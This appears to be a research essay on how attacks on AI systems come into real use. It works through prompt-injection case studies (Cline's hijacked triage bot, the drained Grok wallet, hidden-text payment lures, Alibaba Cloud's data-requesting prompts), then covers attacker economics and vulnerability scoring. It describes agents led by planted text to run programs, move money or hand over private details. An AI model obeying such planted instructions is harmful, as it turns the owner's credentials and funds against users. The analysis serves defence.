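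Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found the planted issue in an archive of GitHub activity. It was twelve days older than Khan's article, though some accounts give the impression that the article led to the break-in. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the article appeared. By 17 February the AI tool no longer existed, and the attacker needed only the stolen token.

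Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of Cline's code. Bargury thinks the attacker found the tests there and reused them. Khan has denied testing on Cline's own repository, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

The evidence linking the planted issue to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. Bargury could not recover the program that the issue pointed to, so the link is inferred from the matching text, the odd failures a few days later and the eventual use of the token. Khan wrote at first that it was unclear how the attacker got in, though the AI tool was the most obvious route.

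The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, but it followed the planted instruction every time in Khan's tests on the copy.

### A harmless release with 4,000 downloads

The unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, without asking the user. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official warning, states that everything else matched the previous release. Most Cline users run it inside a code editor, and those versions were unaffected.

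The Hacker News (2026) cites the security firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to another firm's report in the AI Incident Database. That is about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 was the usual traffic. The count probably includes repeated downloads by automated systems, and the number of people affected is unknown. But Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

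Security specialists disagreed about how serious this was. Cline called the addition benign. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs also rated the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the release as "malicious code". The researcher Yuval Zacharia, quoted by Snyk, pointed out that an attacker who can instruct an agent remotely could use it in place of purpose-built malware.

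Both labels can apply, because the release put software on people's computers without their consent, but the software seems to have done nothing harmful there. Cline reported no evidence that anyone had obtained users' data.

### Bug hunter or criminal

Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward or recognition. The account that filed the issue at Cline had, a day earlier, probed a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The release also looked like a demonstration, because the attacker could have run any program on thousands of computers but chose to install a well-known one that was not malicious.

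The harmless payload suggests that the attack did little damage, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker meant no harm. The attacker may have been testing a stolen credential before using it for something worse, and Cline stopped the attack after eight hours. The account's name closely imitated that of one of GitHub's own accounts. If the anonymous email to Khan came from the same person, the attacker had working credentials for at least a week and then used them on strangers instead of leaving Cline to fix the problem.

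Installing software on strangers' computers goes beyond a test, even if the attacker was trying to make a point, so the case counts as operational use. It reaches step four of the scale because the attacker obtained the credentials and published the release.

### The controls that Cline lacked

Several ordinary precautions could have stopped the attack. Khan recommended limiting the AI tool to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed to sort issues. If it had been unable to run commands, it could still have written a foolish reply, but it could not have started the attacker's program. Khan also advised keeping the shared cache out of the release process and using separate credentials for test versions. Either measure would have made it much harder for the attacker to use the tool to reach a release that ordinary users install.

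Other precautions had nothing to do with AI. Khan's report reached Cline almost four weeks before the planted issue, so reading its security mail could have let the company remove the flaw in time. Even after the theft, deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release. Cline did check, but it relied on a page that showed no active tokens and did not list the stolen one.

Users also had some chance of noticing the attack. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* reports that the release lacked the usual record of where it came from and that a different account had published it. Cline has since replaced its long-lived tokens with a system that issues short-lived credentials to its automated release process.

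Snyk also advises developers never to insert strangers' text directly into a prompt. That advice is hard to follow here, because a tool that sorts issues has to read them. Limiting what the tool can do after it reads them is more dependable.

### The Grok wallet

Grok is a chatbot from the company xAI that replies publicly when users of the social network X mention it. Bankr is a separate service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions when people post instructions on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok.

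CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) draws much of its material from posts by the Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer, who said that whoever controls the X account also controls the wallet. This rule is workable when the account belongs to a person, but Grok writes what strangers ask it to write, so anyone who could get it to post a suitable sentence could spend the money.

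On 4 May 2026 somebody used Grok to take three billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB from Grok's wallet. They first gave the wallet a membership token, which unlocked all of Bankr's transfer functions, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. They then got Grok to publish a reply containing a payment instruction for Bankr, which carried it out. They sold the tokens quickly, and their X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

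A public ledger records the transfer, so there is little doubt that it happened. The attacker's post is no longer online, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it.

The size of the loss is less certain. BeInCrypto reports about $150,000 but also values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time. CryptoSlate values them at $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. At $174,000, each token was worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so a tiny change in its price changes the total by thousands of dollars. Selling so many at once can also lower the price, so the attacker may have received less than these estimates.

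The attacker returned about 80% of the money. The rest was worth about $35,000 at the $174,000 valuation. CryptoSlate reports that he had apparently kept part of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that represents holders of the token, called it outright theft and said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. If so, he returned the money mainly because of the threat of exposure, and a thief who hid their identity better would have had less reason to return any of it.

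The attacker obtained tokens and sold them, so the case reaches step four regardless of the refund. This case is also much clearer than the Cline case, because the motive hardly matters when a stranger has taken the money.

An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass instructions to another. The developers lost this block when they rewrote the software. Programmers routinely run automatic tests to check that a new version still does what the old one did. A test that tried to make a payment from Grok's account would have revealed the missing block before the attacker found it.

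CryptoSlate lists other controls that could have changed the outcome, including a spending limit, a list of approved recipients, human confirmation and a separate review when a wallet gains new powers. Bankr has restored the block in a stricter form and pointed users to optional settings, such as one that stops it from acting on replies on X. But according to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so there was nobody to turn on optional settings, and only a limit that applied by default would have helped.

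Grok only rephrased a user's message, as it does for many people every day. The harm came from the link between its public replies and the wallet. xAI could filter replies that look like commands to other programs, but anyone can build a program that acts on posts on X, and xAI may not know that it exists.

### Small payments that no agent is known to have made

In early July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* on a scam website designed for AI agents that can make payments. The site posed as software documentation, and its hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as a normal step towards fixing an error. Human visitors saw a request for the same fee, so the scammer was trying to cheat people as well as agents. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub projects, which led to similar pages.

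Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool and tested it with 26 language models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test took place in a closed environment without real money. The researchers set no spending limit so that they could measure the greatest possible exposure.

They found no proof that an agent had paid the scammer. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received money, but every payment it received was larger than the amount the site asked for. An agent could still have paid by card, because the site also accepted cards and outsiders can't see those payments. Based on this evidence, the case is at step three.

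Even so, OECD's AI-written summary, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), presents a laboratory result as a real crime, saying that agents made unauthorised payments and that users lost money. Zscaler had encouraged the mistake by saying that its test showed "measurable real-world impact".

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects the scammer chose a price low enough to stay within an agent's spending limit. A limit that would have saved most of the Grok wallet would not stop a single $3 payment, but it would keep the loss small. The scammer would need 58,000 such payments to collect $174,000.

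Banker advises users to require human approval for every payment. Approval is a good defence against an unexpected transfer of thousands of dollars, but a weaker one against a plausible licence fee, because the page was built to convince people as well as agents. A list of approved sellers would stop the payment more reliably but would be less flexible.

In a second case, Zscaler found a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that told AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models tested accepted the copy when the researchers also showed them the real site. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. No payment tool was involved. Limiting the agent's permissions would not have helped, because the danger was that users would follow the agent's advice and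 visit the site themselves.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions to visiting agents

In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, one of the world's largest cloud companies, sent planted text to an AI agent. A Chinese developer was using the agent with the company's official command-line tool to check on computers and databases rented from Alibaba Cloud. After about an hour, some requests returned a long message written for the agent instead of the expected data.

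The message asked for the user's login name and email address, the agent's model, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026). None of this was needed to answer the requests. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the message made further access depend on the agent's cooperation.

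The developer checked whether someone had intercepted the connection. The messages came with a valid security certificate for Alibaba's address, and they also appeared in a different program that identified itself as the official tool. The developer ran these checks on their own computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. But on 2 December the company confirmed that it had sent such messages.

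Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as a defence against suspected automated abuse. It said that a high rate of requests had triggered them and that it would use any details it collected only for security. It promised to stop sending such prompts. This does not fully explain why the developer later received the message after a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have led the company to flag the account, but it has not said so.

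There is no evidence that any agent handed over the information. The developer's agent did not, and Alibaba has not said whether it received data from others. This was operational use at step three, whether or not the security explanation is true. Website owners who plant text to keep AI programs away do something similar, but Alibaba asked for private details from paying customers.

The company could have identified agents more openly. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes an optional setting of the same tool that marks each request as coming from an agent, for troubleshooting and statistics. The company could also have slowed or refused the suspicious requests and told the user why.

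Checking the sender would not have helped the customer because the sender was genuine. A rule that let the agent contact only Alibaba would also have failed, since the message told it to send the details to another address on Alibaba's own site. A customer could have run the agent in an isolated environment without personal files or unrelated settings, and could also have allowed only the requests that the task needed. Even with these measures, the agent would still have had access to the task and the instructions, because it needs both to work.

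### Whether to blame the model or its permissions

One way to assign blame is to change one part of the system at a time and ask whether the attack would have failed. The change could be a model that never followed planted text, with the same permissions, or the same model with only the permissions it needed for its job.

| Case | A model that never follows planted text | Only the permissions needed for the job |
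|---|---|---|
| Requests hidden in CVs | Would have stopped it | Little help, because ranking applicants is the job |
| Cline | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it, because sorting issues does not require running programs |
| Grok wallet | Uncertain, because Grok was answering its user | Would have stopped it, because answering questions does not require spending money |
| $3 licence fee | Would have stopped it | Depends on whether the agent's job includes buying things |
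| Alibaba Cloud | Would have stopped it | Would have protected personal files, but not the task or instructions |

The first remedy looks better in the table, but no developer can provide it. Cline and Bankr could have used the second at the time, with ordinary software and at little cost. The companies that connected the models to credentials and money therefore deserve most of the blame in the two cases with known consequences. Snyk reaches a similar view of Cline, and CryptoSlate calls the wallet theft a failure of controls.

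Computer scientists knew about this kind of failure long before language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of a billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

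Bankr made almost the same mistake. It checked that an instruction came from Grok's account but not whose wishes it expressed. Hardy's remedy was to attach the authority to the request, so that a program acting for a user can do only what that user could do. Under that rule, a stranger who asked Grok to write something could not have moved Grok's money. The rule is harder to apply to a language model that combines text from many people in one answer, because it is often unclear whom the model is acting for.

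Model developers share the blame for hijacked agents with whoever sets the permissions. People buy agents because they can act without constant supervision, and a company that removes every risky permission is left with a chatbot. If the company requires approval instead, an employee who confirms dozens of routine steps a day may approve a harmful one without reading it. A model that better resists hijacking sends that employee fewer harmful requests. Suppliers also choose which settings are easy to turn on. The component that Cline used let Cline's developers combine two risky settings, one allowing any GitHub user to start the tool and another allowing the tool to run commands.

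Permissions also fail as a defence if the attacker can change them. In August 2025 criminals spread malicious versions of Nx, a package of tools for programmers. According to Snyk, the malicious code started AI assistants already on the victims' computers, turned off their requests for approval and used them to look for credentials. The attackers could already run code on those machines, so they did not need to trick an agent through a web page. The approval step failed because any program on the computer could turn it off. Similarly, the gift of a membership token reportedly expanded what Grok's wallet could do.

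A limit works best where neither the model nor the sender of a message can change it, such as at the bank that processes the payments or in the service that holds the publishing credentials. If an agent has to buy from unfamiliar sellers, even a well-placed limit will let some small frauds through. The agent's owner has to decide how much they can afford to lose before a person looks at the account.

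## Which factors decided the transition

Permissions determine how much an attacker can take from a hijacked system, but they don't fully explain when people start to use an attack. Pranksters used prompt injection in 2022 against a bot that could only post on Twitter, while EchoLeak put companies' confidential files at risk and has no known victim. The other four factors also fail to separate the attacks in use from those still in the laboratory. Two broader conditions explain more: whether an easier method would serve the same goal, and whether there is a system worth attacking.

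### The four histories side by side

The table describes each attack at the time of its first credible use.

| | Digital adversarial examples | Physical patches | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2004 (spam filters), 2013 (image networks) | 2016 (printed images, spectacles) | Between 2006 and 2010 (spam filters) | September 2022 (GPT-3) |
| First credible use | Before 2004, by spammers | 2026, striped trucks, if aimed at drones | 2016, Tay; 2017–18, Gmail's spam filter | September 2022, prank on a recruitment bot |
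| Access | No view of the model, but spammers could see whether mail arrived | None known | Anyone with an account could supply training data | Anyone could write to the bot and read its replies |
| Noise tolerance | High, because text arrives unchanged | Unknown, and probably different for each sensor | High, because messages and spam reports arrive unchanged | High, because text arrives unchanged |
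| Targeting | A chosen filter | The enemy's drones, whatever software they run | A chosen system | A chosen bot |
| Reliability | Not measured in the field | Unknown | Tay posted racist messages; result at Gmail unknown | High enough for a prank |
| Permissions | Deliver or block mail | Pick out targets, often with a human operator | Post messages (Tay); deliver or block mail (Gmail) | Post messages |

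Spammers were using attacks on AI systems before researchers were, and pranksters caught up with the researchers in less than a month. Physical patches took about ten years to move from the laboratory to real-world use, or seven if the Russian crews who laid tyres on bombers in 2023 meant to confuse machine vision.

The dates depend on how each attack is defined. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal used an adversarial example computed from a gradient, so if the first column counted only those, it would have no date of use. People used prompt injection almost immediately, but the Cline break-in and the theft from Grok's wallet came more than three years later.

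### Testing each factor twice

A factor is necessary if nobody uses an attack without it, and sufficient if people always use an attack that has it. A single clear counterexample refutes either claim.

| Factor | Use without it | Present without known use |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Striped trucks, painted without any known access to the drones' software | Gmail's file-type model, which anyone could download |
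| Noise tolerance | Striped trucks, painted without public proof that the stripes work in the field | Altered speed limit signs that consistently misled a commercial car in 2019 |
| Targeting | Nightshade, whose users don't know which developer will take their pictures | EchoLeak, which let an outsider choose the company |
| Reliability | Instructions on web pages, which models followed in 1.6% of trials | The Cylance bypass, which worked on at least half of the malicious files tested |
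| Permissions | The recruitment bot, which could only post messages | EchoLeak, where the assistant could read a company's files and data could leave |

By this test, no factor is necessary or sufficient. The result for noise tolerance is the least certain, because the stripes may work better than anyone outside the two armies knows. If the stripes were not meant for drones, Nightshade would still show that access is not necessary, since an artist can't query a model that hasn't been trained yet.

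Like EchoLeak, other attacks have exploited an AI agent's permissions without any reported crime. In July 2026, four research teams hijacked AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Researchers are finding vulnerable agents much faster than anyone is reporting thefts.

The left-hand column mostly contains attempts, and success seems to require more. Attackers got what they wanted in the cases of the padded spam, the altered advertising images, the Shanghai tax fraud, Tay, the recruitment bot, Cline and the Grok wallet. In all seven, they could probably see quite soon whether an attempt had worked, and none of them needed the model's parameters. Quick feedback may therefore be the part of access that matters most, and someone who poisons a public dataset lacks it.

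Theft requires some system permissions almost by definition, because nobody can take money through a system that can't release money or anything worth money.

Strength in one factor can also make up for weakness in another. A success rate of 1.6% can be enough for a website owner who plants text that many models read, but not for a thief with one chance at a bank. An attacker therefore only needs the attempt as a whole to be worth the trouble.

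### Cheaper ways to the same goal

The economic argument starts from the premise that attackers choose the cheapest method that serves their goal. Payment cards are good evidence for this. *The Iterated Weakest Link* reports that after British banks introduced chip cards with PINs, criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money at foreign cash machines, which lacked the protection. In 2010 Murdoch and colleagues showed that a payment terminal could be made to accept a card without the correct PIN. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) saw little reason for criminals to copy this elegant attack, because European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection.

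The premise is weaker for people who want amusement or recognition, since a difficult attack may bring more of both. Even for criminals, there is limited evidence on how they choose attacks. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study what leads its members to adopt new attacks, because the factors behind their decisions were unclear and unmeasured.

Laboratory methods are often harder to carry out than ordinary fraud, theft or vandalism. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined the scenarios that researchers used to justify their work on tiny changes to images. One was a stop sign altered to make self-driving cars crash. Anyone who wanted that result could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

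The weakness in other scenarios was that a person might check the result. An attack designed to be invisible to people has little value when the attacker also needs to deceive them. If a cash machine misreads an altered cheque, a bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it, so a traditional forgery may work better. Patterned spectacles might get an intruder past a face recognition camera, but a good disguise would also get them past the guard.

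Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could mislead only with changes too small for people to notice, and found none. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with the visible changes because they want to see the fight.

Crude changes also worked against a defence built to stop subtle ones. Gilmer's group tested what was then the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits. It failed completely when they altered the background around each digit but left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image, placed at random each time, caused an error after a median of six attempts.

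Unlike the digit tests, which are experiments, the scenarios are arguments about what a sensible attacker would do. Gilmer and colleagues call them sketches that may miss facts about the systems involved. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, saw the risk somewhat differently. He argued that it matters for security whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models and repeatable. Repeatability matters because an attack that takes a lot of effort to develop can take little effort per use if it works repeatedly.

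Whether the attack is profitable depends on the size of the campaign. Suppose a computed attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns a spammer one cent more per message than the old tricks. The spammer needs to send five million messages to recover the money. If AI tools reduced the development cost to $500, 50,000 messages would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show how a laboratory method could become profitable without becoming more effective.

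### Why many attacks that work don't pay

Florêncio and Herley argued on economic grounds that an attack does not come into use just because it works technically. They started from a puzzle about passwords. One survey had found that 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% lost money each year. If criminals exploited every weakness, most of these people should have been victims.

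Their answer was that a criminal on the internet usually attacks a crowd and can't tell in advance who is vulnerable. In simplified form, the profit is

profit = (1 − b) × N × s × g − C

where N is the number of people attacked, s the share who fall for the attack, g the average gain from each of them, b the probability that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C the total cost. An attack can work perfectly on some people and still lose money if there are too few of them.

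Suppose that 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the user name for 1%. If these three chances are independent, a criminal using the program gets into one account for every million people attacked. If that account holds $100, the criminal earns a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. Everyone who tries the attack gets into the same accounts, so a hundred criminals would have to share the money, and each would earn a ten-thousandth of a cent per person.

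Variety protects people from attacks. Bad passwords do less harm when they are bad in different ways, because no single attack then works on enough victims to be profitable. AI may remove some of this protection, because when many companies share a language model, one effective instruction raises the attack's success rate against all of them at once.

Breaking into a system also doesn't guarantee a profit. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need helpers to receive the money and send it on in a way that banks can't reverse, and the difficulty of finding these helpers limits theft more than the difficulty of stealing passwords. Even a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

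The attacker who took cryptocurrency from the Grok wallet could sell it immediately, and no bank could reverse the transfer. The documents that EchoLeak exposed would have been harder to turn into money, because a thief would have had to identify the valuable ones and then find a buyer or someone to blackmail.

Florêncio and Herley's model covers attacks on large numbers of consumers, whereas the Grok thief had a single target. Herley (2010) argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attack requiring effort for each victim is profitable only if a few victims are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can see which they are. Both conditions held for the two hijacked agents. The contents of a cryptocurrency wallet are usually public, and so were the settings of Cline's AI tool, which provided a route to a program with millions of users. An equally vulnerable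 agent inside a company's private network would be much harder for a stranger to find.

### Whether the targets were missing

A rival explanation is that criminals ignored attacks on AI models until recently because AI systems had little worth stealing and a misled model could do little for an attacker. On this view, criminals became interested once companies gave AI systems the power to act.

In its account of instructions planted on the web, Google wrote that attackers weigh costs against benefits. It said that such attacks had seemed exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Forcepoint similarly said that an attack's impact grows with the AI system's privileges, Help Net Security reported.

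Under the economic explanation, which emphasises the cost C in the profit formula, attackers should adopt a laboratory method when it becomes cheaper or when simpler methods stop working. Under the deployment explanation, which emphasises the gain g, they should adopt it when systems acquire new powers, even if the attack itself stays the same.

The history of prompt injection supports the deployment explanation. The attack was easy from the start, since anyone could type the text by hand, and developers have since made leading models harder to mislead. If the effort required had been the main obstacle, the serious cases should have come early. They came in 2026, after Cline had let a model run commands and Bankr had let Grok's posts trigger transfers of money.

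The Grok wallet gives the clearest evidence, because Bankr had once blocked instructions from Grok. Strangers could get Grok to repeat a sentence with or without that block, but they could spend its money only after Bankr's developers accidentally removed the block.

The evidence from filters favours the cost explanation. Criminals have had to get past spam filters for more than twenty years, and virus scanners and phishing detectors also block them, so there was no shortage of valuable targets. If a lack of targets had kept gradient methods in the laboratory, criminals should have used them against these filters first. Yet the evasive phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined relied on decades-old tricks.

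Neither explanation alone accounts for the striped trucks. The Russian army had a reason to disguise trucks from machines once Ukrainian drones used machine vision to hunt them, which explains the timing. Paint was cheap and quick to apply, which may be why nobody seems to have computed a pattern. Altered road signs don't help distinguish between the explanations, because few cars act on signs by themselves and knocking a sign over would be easier than altering it.

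Data poisoning fits neither explanation well. The experiments with expired domains and 250 documents suggest that it can be cheap, and widely used models are valuable targets. Yet nobody has documented an outsider corrupting a large language model's training for profit. Unless successful attacks have gone unnoticed, a better explanation seems to be that attackers have little control over whom the poisoning affects and must wait a long time to learn whether it worked.

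The economic argument can never be proved wrong if any obstacle can count as a cost, because every unused attack can then be called too expensive. Its defenders could say, for example, that the formula also covers poisoning because poor targeting lowers s and slow feedback raises C. A fair test would estimate the costs before anyone knew which attacks criminals would adopt. Apruzzese and colleagues found in their review that researchers have rarely supplied the figures.

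### Small numbers and secret attacks

Four histories are a small sample, but this does little damage to the finding that no factor is necessary or sufficient, because each of those claims needs only one counterexample. It matters much more for positive claims, such as the idea that success requires quick feedback. If a share q of all successes happened without such feedback, the chance of seeing none among seven independent cases would be

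(1 − q)⁷

Even if all seven successful attacks involved feedback, as many as a third of successes could happen without it. At that rate, a random sample of seven would still have more than a 5% chance of including only attacks with feedback. The seven are also not a random sample, because outsiders are more likely to hear about attacks with visible results, which also give the attacker feedback.

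Isolating one factor is hard because several changed together. Between 2022 and 2026, language models gained permissions and became more capable and more common, while attackers got AI tools of their own. Snyk describes the attack on Cline as a combination of well-understood weaknesses, of which prompt injection was only one. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written summary, attributes the incident to both the wallet's permissions and inadequate controls on prompts.

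Changes within a single system help show which factors mattered, because much else stays the same. Two examples are the removal of Bankr's block and Cline's installation of its AI tool, 38 days before a stranger filed the planted issue. Researchers could get better evidence by setting up decoy agents that differ only in their permissions, making those permissions visible, and counting how often strangers attack each one.

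Secret use by states is a harder problem for the test. It could not change the "use without it" column, which relies on documented cases, but it could remove examples from the other column, which relies on the absence of known cases. If an intelligence service had used the public copy of Gmail's model before Google changed its defences, that model would no longer be an example of access without use.

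The economic argument is also weaker for states. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers who don't want money, as well as "advanced persistent threats", the long, well-funded campaigns usually associated with governments. An attacker who wants one particular person's files looks for that person's weakest point and may accept costs that would make fraud unprofitable. Subtlety can also justify extra expense. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before it is detected.

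Spies can also steal passwords and bribe employees, which will often be easier than a computed attack. But they have more reason than criminals to put extra effort into a method that leaves no obvious trace, and of these attacks, data poisoning would probably be the hardest to detect.

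## How to judge a newly published vulnerability

When researchers publish a new attack on AI systems, defenders and officials have to decide how urgently to act before anyone knows whether criminals will use it. They can't treat every report as an emergency, because each fix takes time and money. They can start from the record for ordinary software, where security companies have long counted how many published flaws attackers go on to exploit.

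### How many flaws attackers exploit

MITRE maintains the main public catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw's identifier is also called a CVE. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that found evidence of exploitation for only 5% of vulnerabilities. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts the share at about 6%.

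*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower figure, 1.4%, but it measures something else. It compares the 495 flaws for which VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 with the number of new CVEs in the same six months. About one in nine of the 495 had been public for more than four years.

VulnCheck's ratio of exploited flaws to published CVEs has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published CVEs has grown faster than the number of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026 there were 45% more new CVEs than in the previous six months, but only 10% more newly exploited flaws. The ratio may fall further, since new CVEs are expected to rise from 48,171 in 2025 to 70,135 in 2026, according to a forecast cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program,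 Says CISA* (2026).

If a defender knows nothing else about a flaw, the chance that attackers will exploit it is therefore a few percent. Further evidence changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × (E₁ / E₀)

Here E₁ is how often such evidence appears for flaws that attackers later exploit, and E₀ is how often it appears for other flaws. Suppose the starting probability of exploitation is 2% and a certain kind of demonstration is ten times more common among flaws that attackers later exploit than among the others, a ratio invented for this example. Seeing that demonstration raises the probability to about 17%. A striking demonstration can therefore be a reason to consider an attack much more likely than before, but still improbable.

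Published attack code is evidence that a vulnerability can be used in the real world, but that evidence may be getting weaker. CIO Dive reports that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, 16.5% more than in 2024. AI had generated much of the additional code, and much of that code did not work.

### Scores, lists and deadlines

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attack on a CVE within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on attacks that a few security companies had detected among their customers calculates the score from several thousand inputs.

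Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of EPSS for 15 June 2026. By the company's own figures, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Empirical Security also explains that severity alone is a poor guide, because a company that fixed every flaw rated 7 or higher out of 10 would have to deal with more than half of all published flaws.

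An EPSS score is easy to misread because it covers only 30 days. A score of 2% sounds negligible, but if it stayed the same for twelve such periods, and the periods were independent, the chance of at least one observed attack would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹² ≈ 22%

The model also ignores past exploitation, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. Mell and Spring propose taking the highest of three figures:

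probability = max(EPSS, KEV, LEV)

KEV is 1 if the flaw is on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities and 0 if not. LEV uses past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that somebody has already observed an attack. Its margin of error is unknown.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes the best-known list of exploited flaws. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier and an available remedy, and must matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the list had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs.

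In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the rules. They combine the list with three other questions: whether strangers can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or only partial control. These are some of the possible results:

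| On CISA's list | Publicly reachable | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial or total | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and a check for signs of a break-in |

An agency may therefore have three days to fix a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, while it has two weeks to fix an exploited flaw on an isolated system.

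Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity, also records "exploit maturity" as "attacked", "proof-of-concept" or "unreported". Rapid7 (2023) explains that the affected organisation has to assess this itself. If nobody does, the calculation treats the flaw as attacked, the worst case, according to the docs.rs documentation for *cvss 2.2.0*, a program that computes the scores. A high score may therefore reflect a missing assessment instead of a real attack.

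### Why AI flaws often fall outside these systems

Many AI flaws never receive a CVE identifier. OpenAI (2025) does not assign one for jailbreaks and similar model behaviour, and generally does not for flaws on its own servers. Microsoft did assign one to EchoLeak, a flaw it fixed on its own servers, so whether a flaw gets an identifier depends partly on the vendor. A flaw without one has no EPSS score and can't appear on CISA's list, so its absence from both is no evidence that attackers have ignored it.

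There are good reasons not to give every model weakness a CVE identifier. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the catalogue exists to track separate, fixable flaws, whereas all models are susceptible to adversarial examples. A separate entry for each model would not show what to repair. NVIDIA would instead assign identifiers to the surrounding software, with a possible exception for models deliberately given a backdoor. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group has drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive an identifier, and the group also attributed most of the problems to applications.

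AI flaws are also harder to confirm than conventional ones, which often produce the same result every time. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that problems with a model have to meet a statistical standard. One screenshot of a chatbot obeying a planted instruction does not show how often it would do so. CISA's rules fit such cases awkwardly because they count a low chance of total control as only partial control. This understates the danger when an attacker can try a thousand times, though it may be reasonable for a single attempt.

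Statistics on AI products can also mislead, because attackers can break into a server that runs AI without deceiving a model. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. In the case it describes in most detail, attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, stole credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The case shows that criminals are interested in the servers companies use to run AI.

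Nobody knows what share of published attacks on AI models are used in the real world, because there is no complete count of either the published attacks or the ones in use. In ordinary software, a few percent of published vulnerabilities are exploited, but that figure is only a rough first guess for attacks on models.

### Six questions in order

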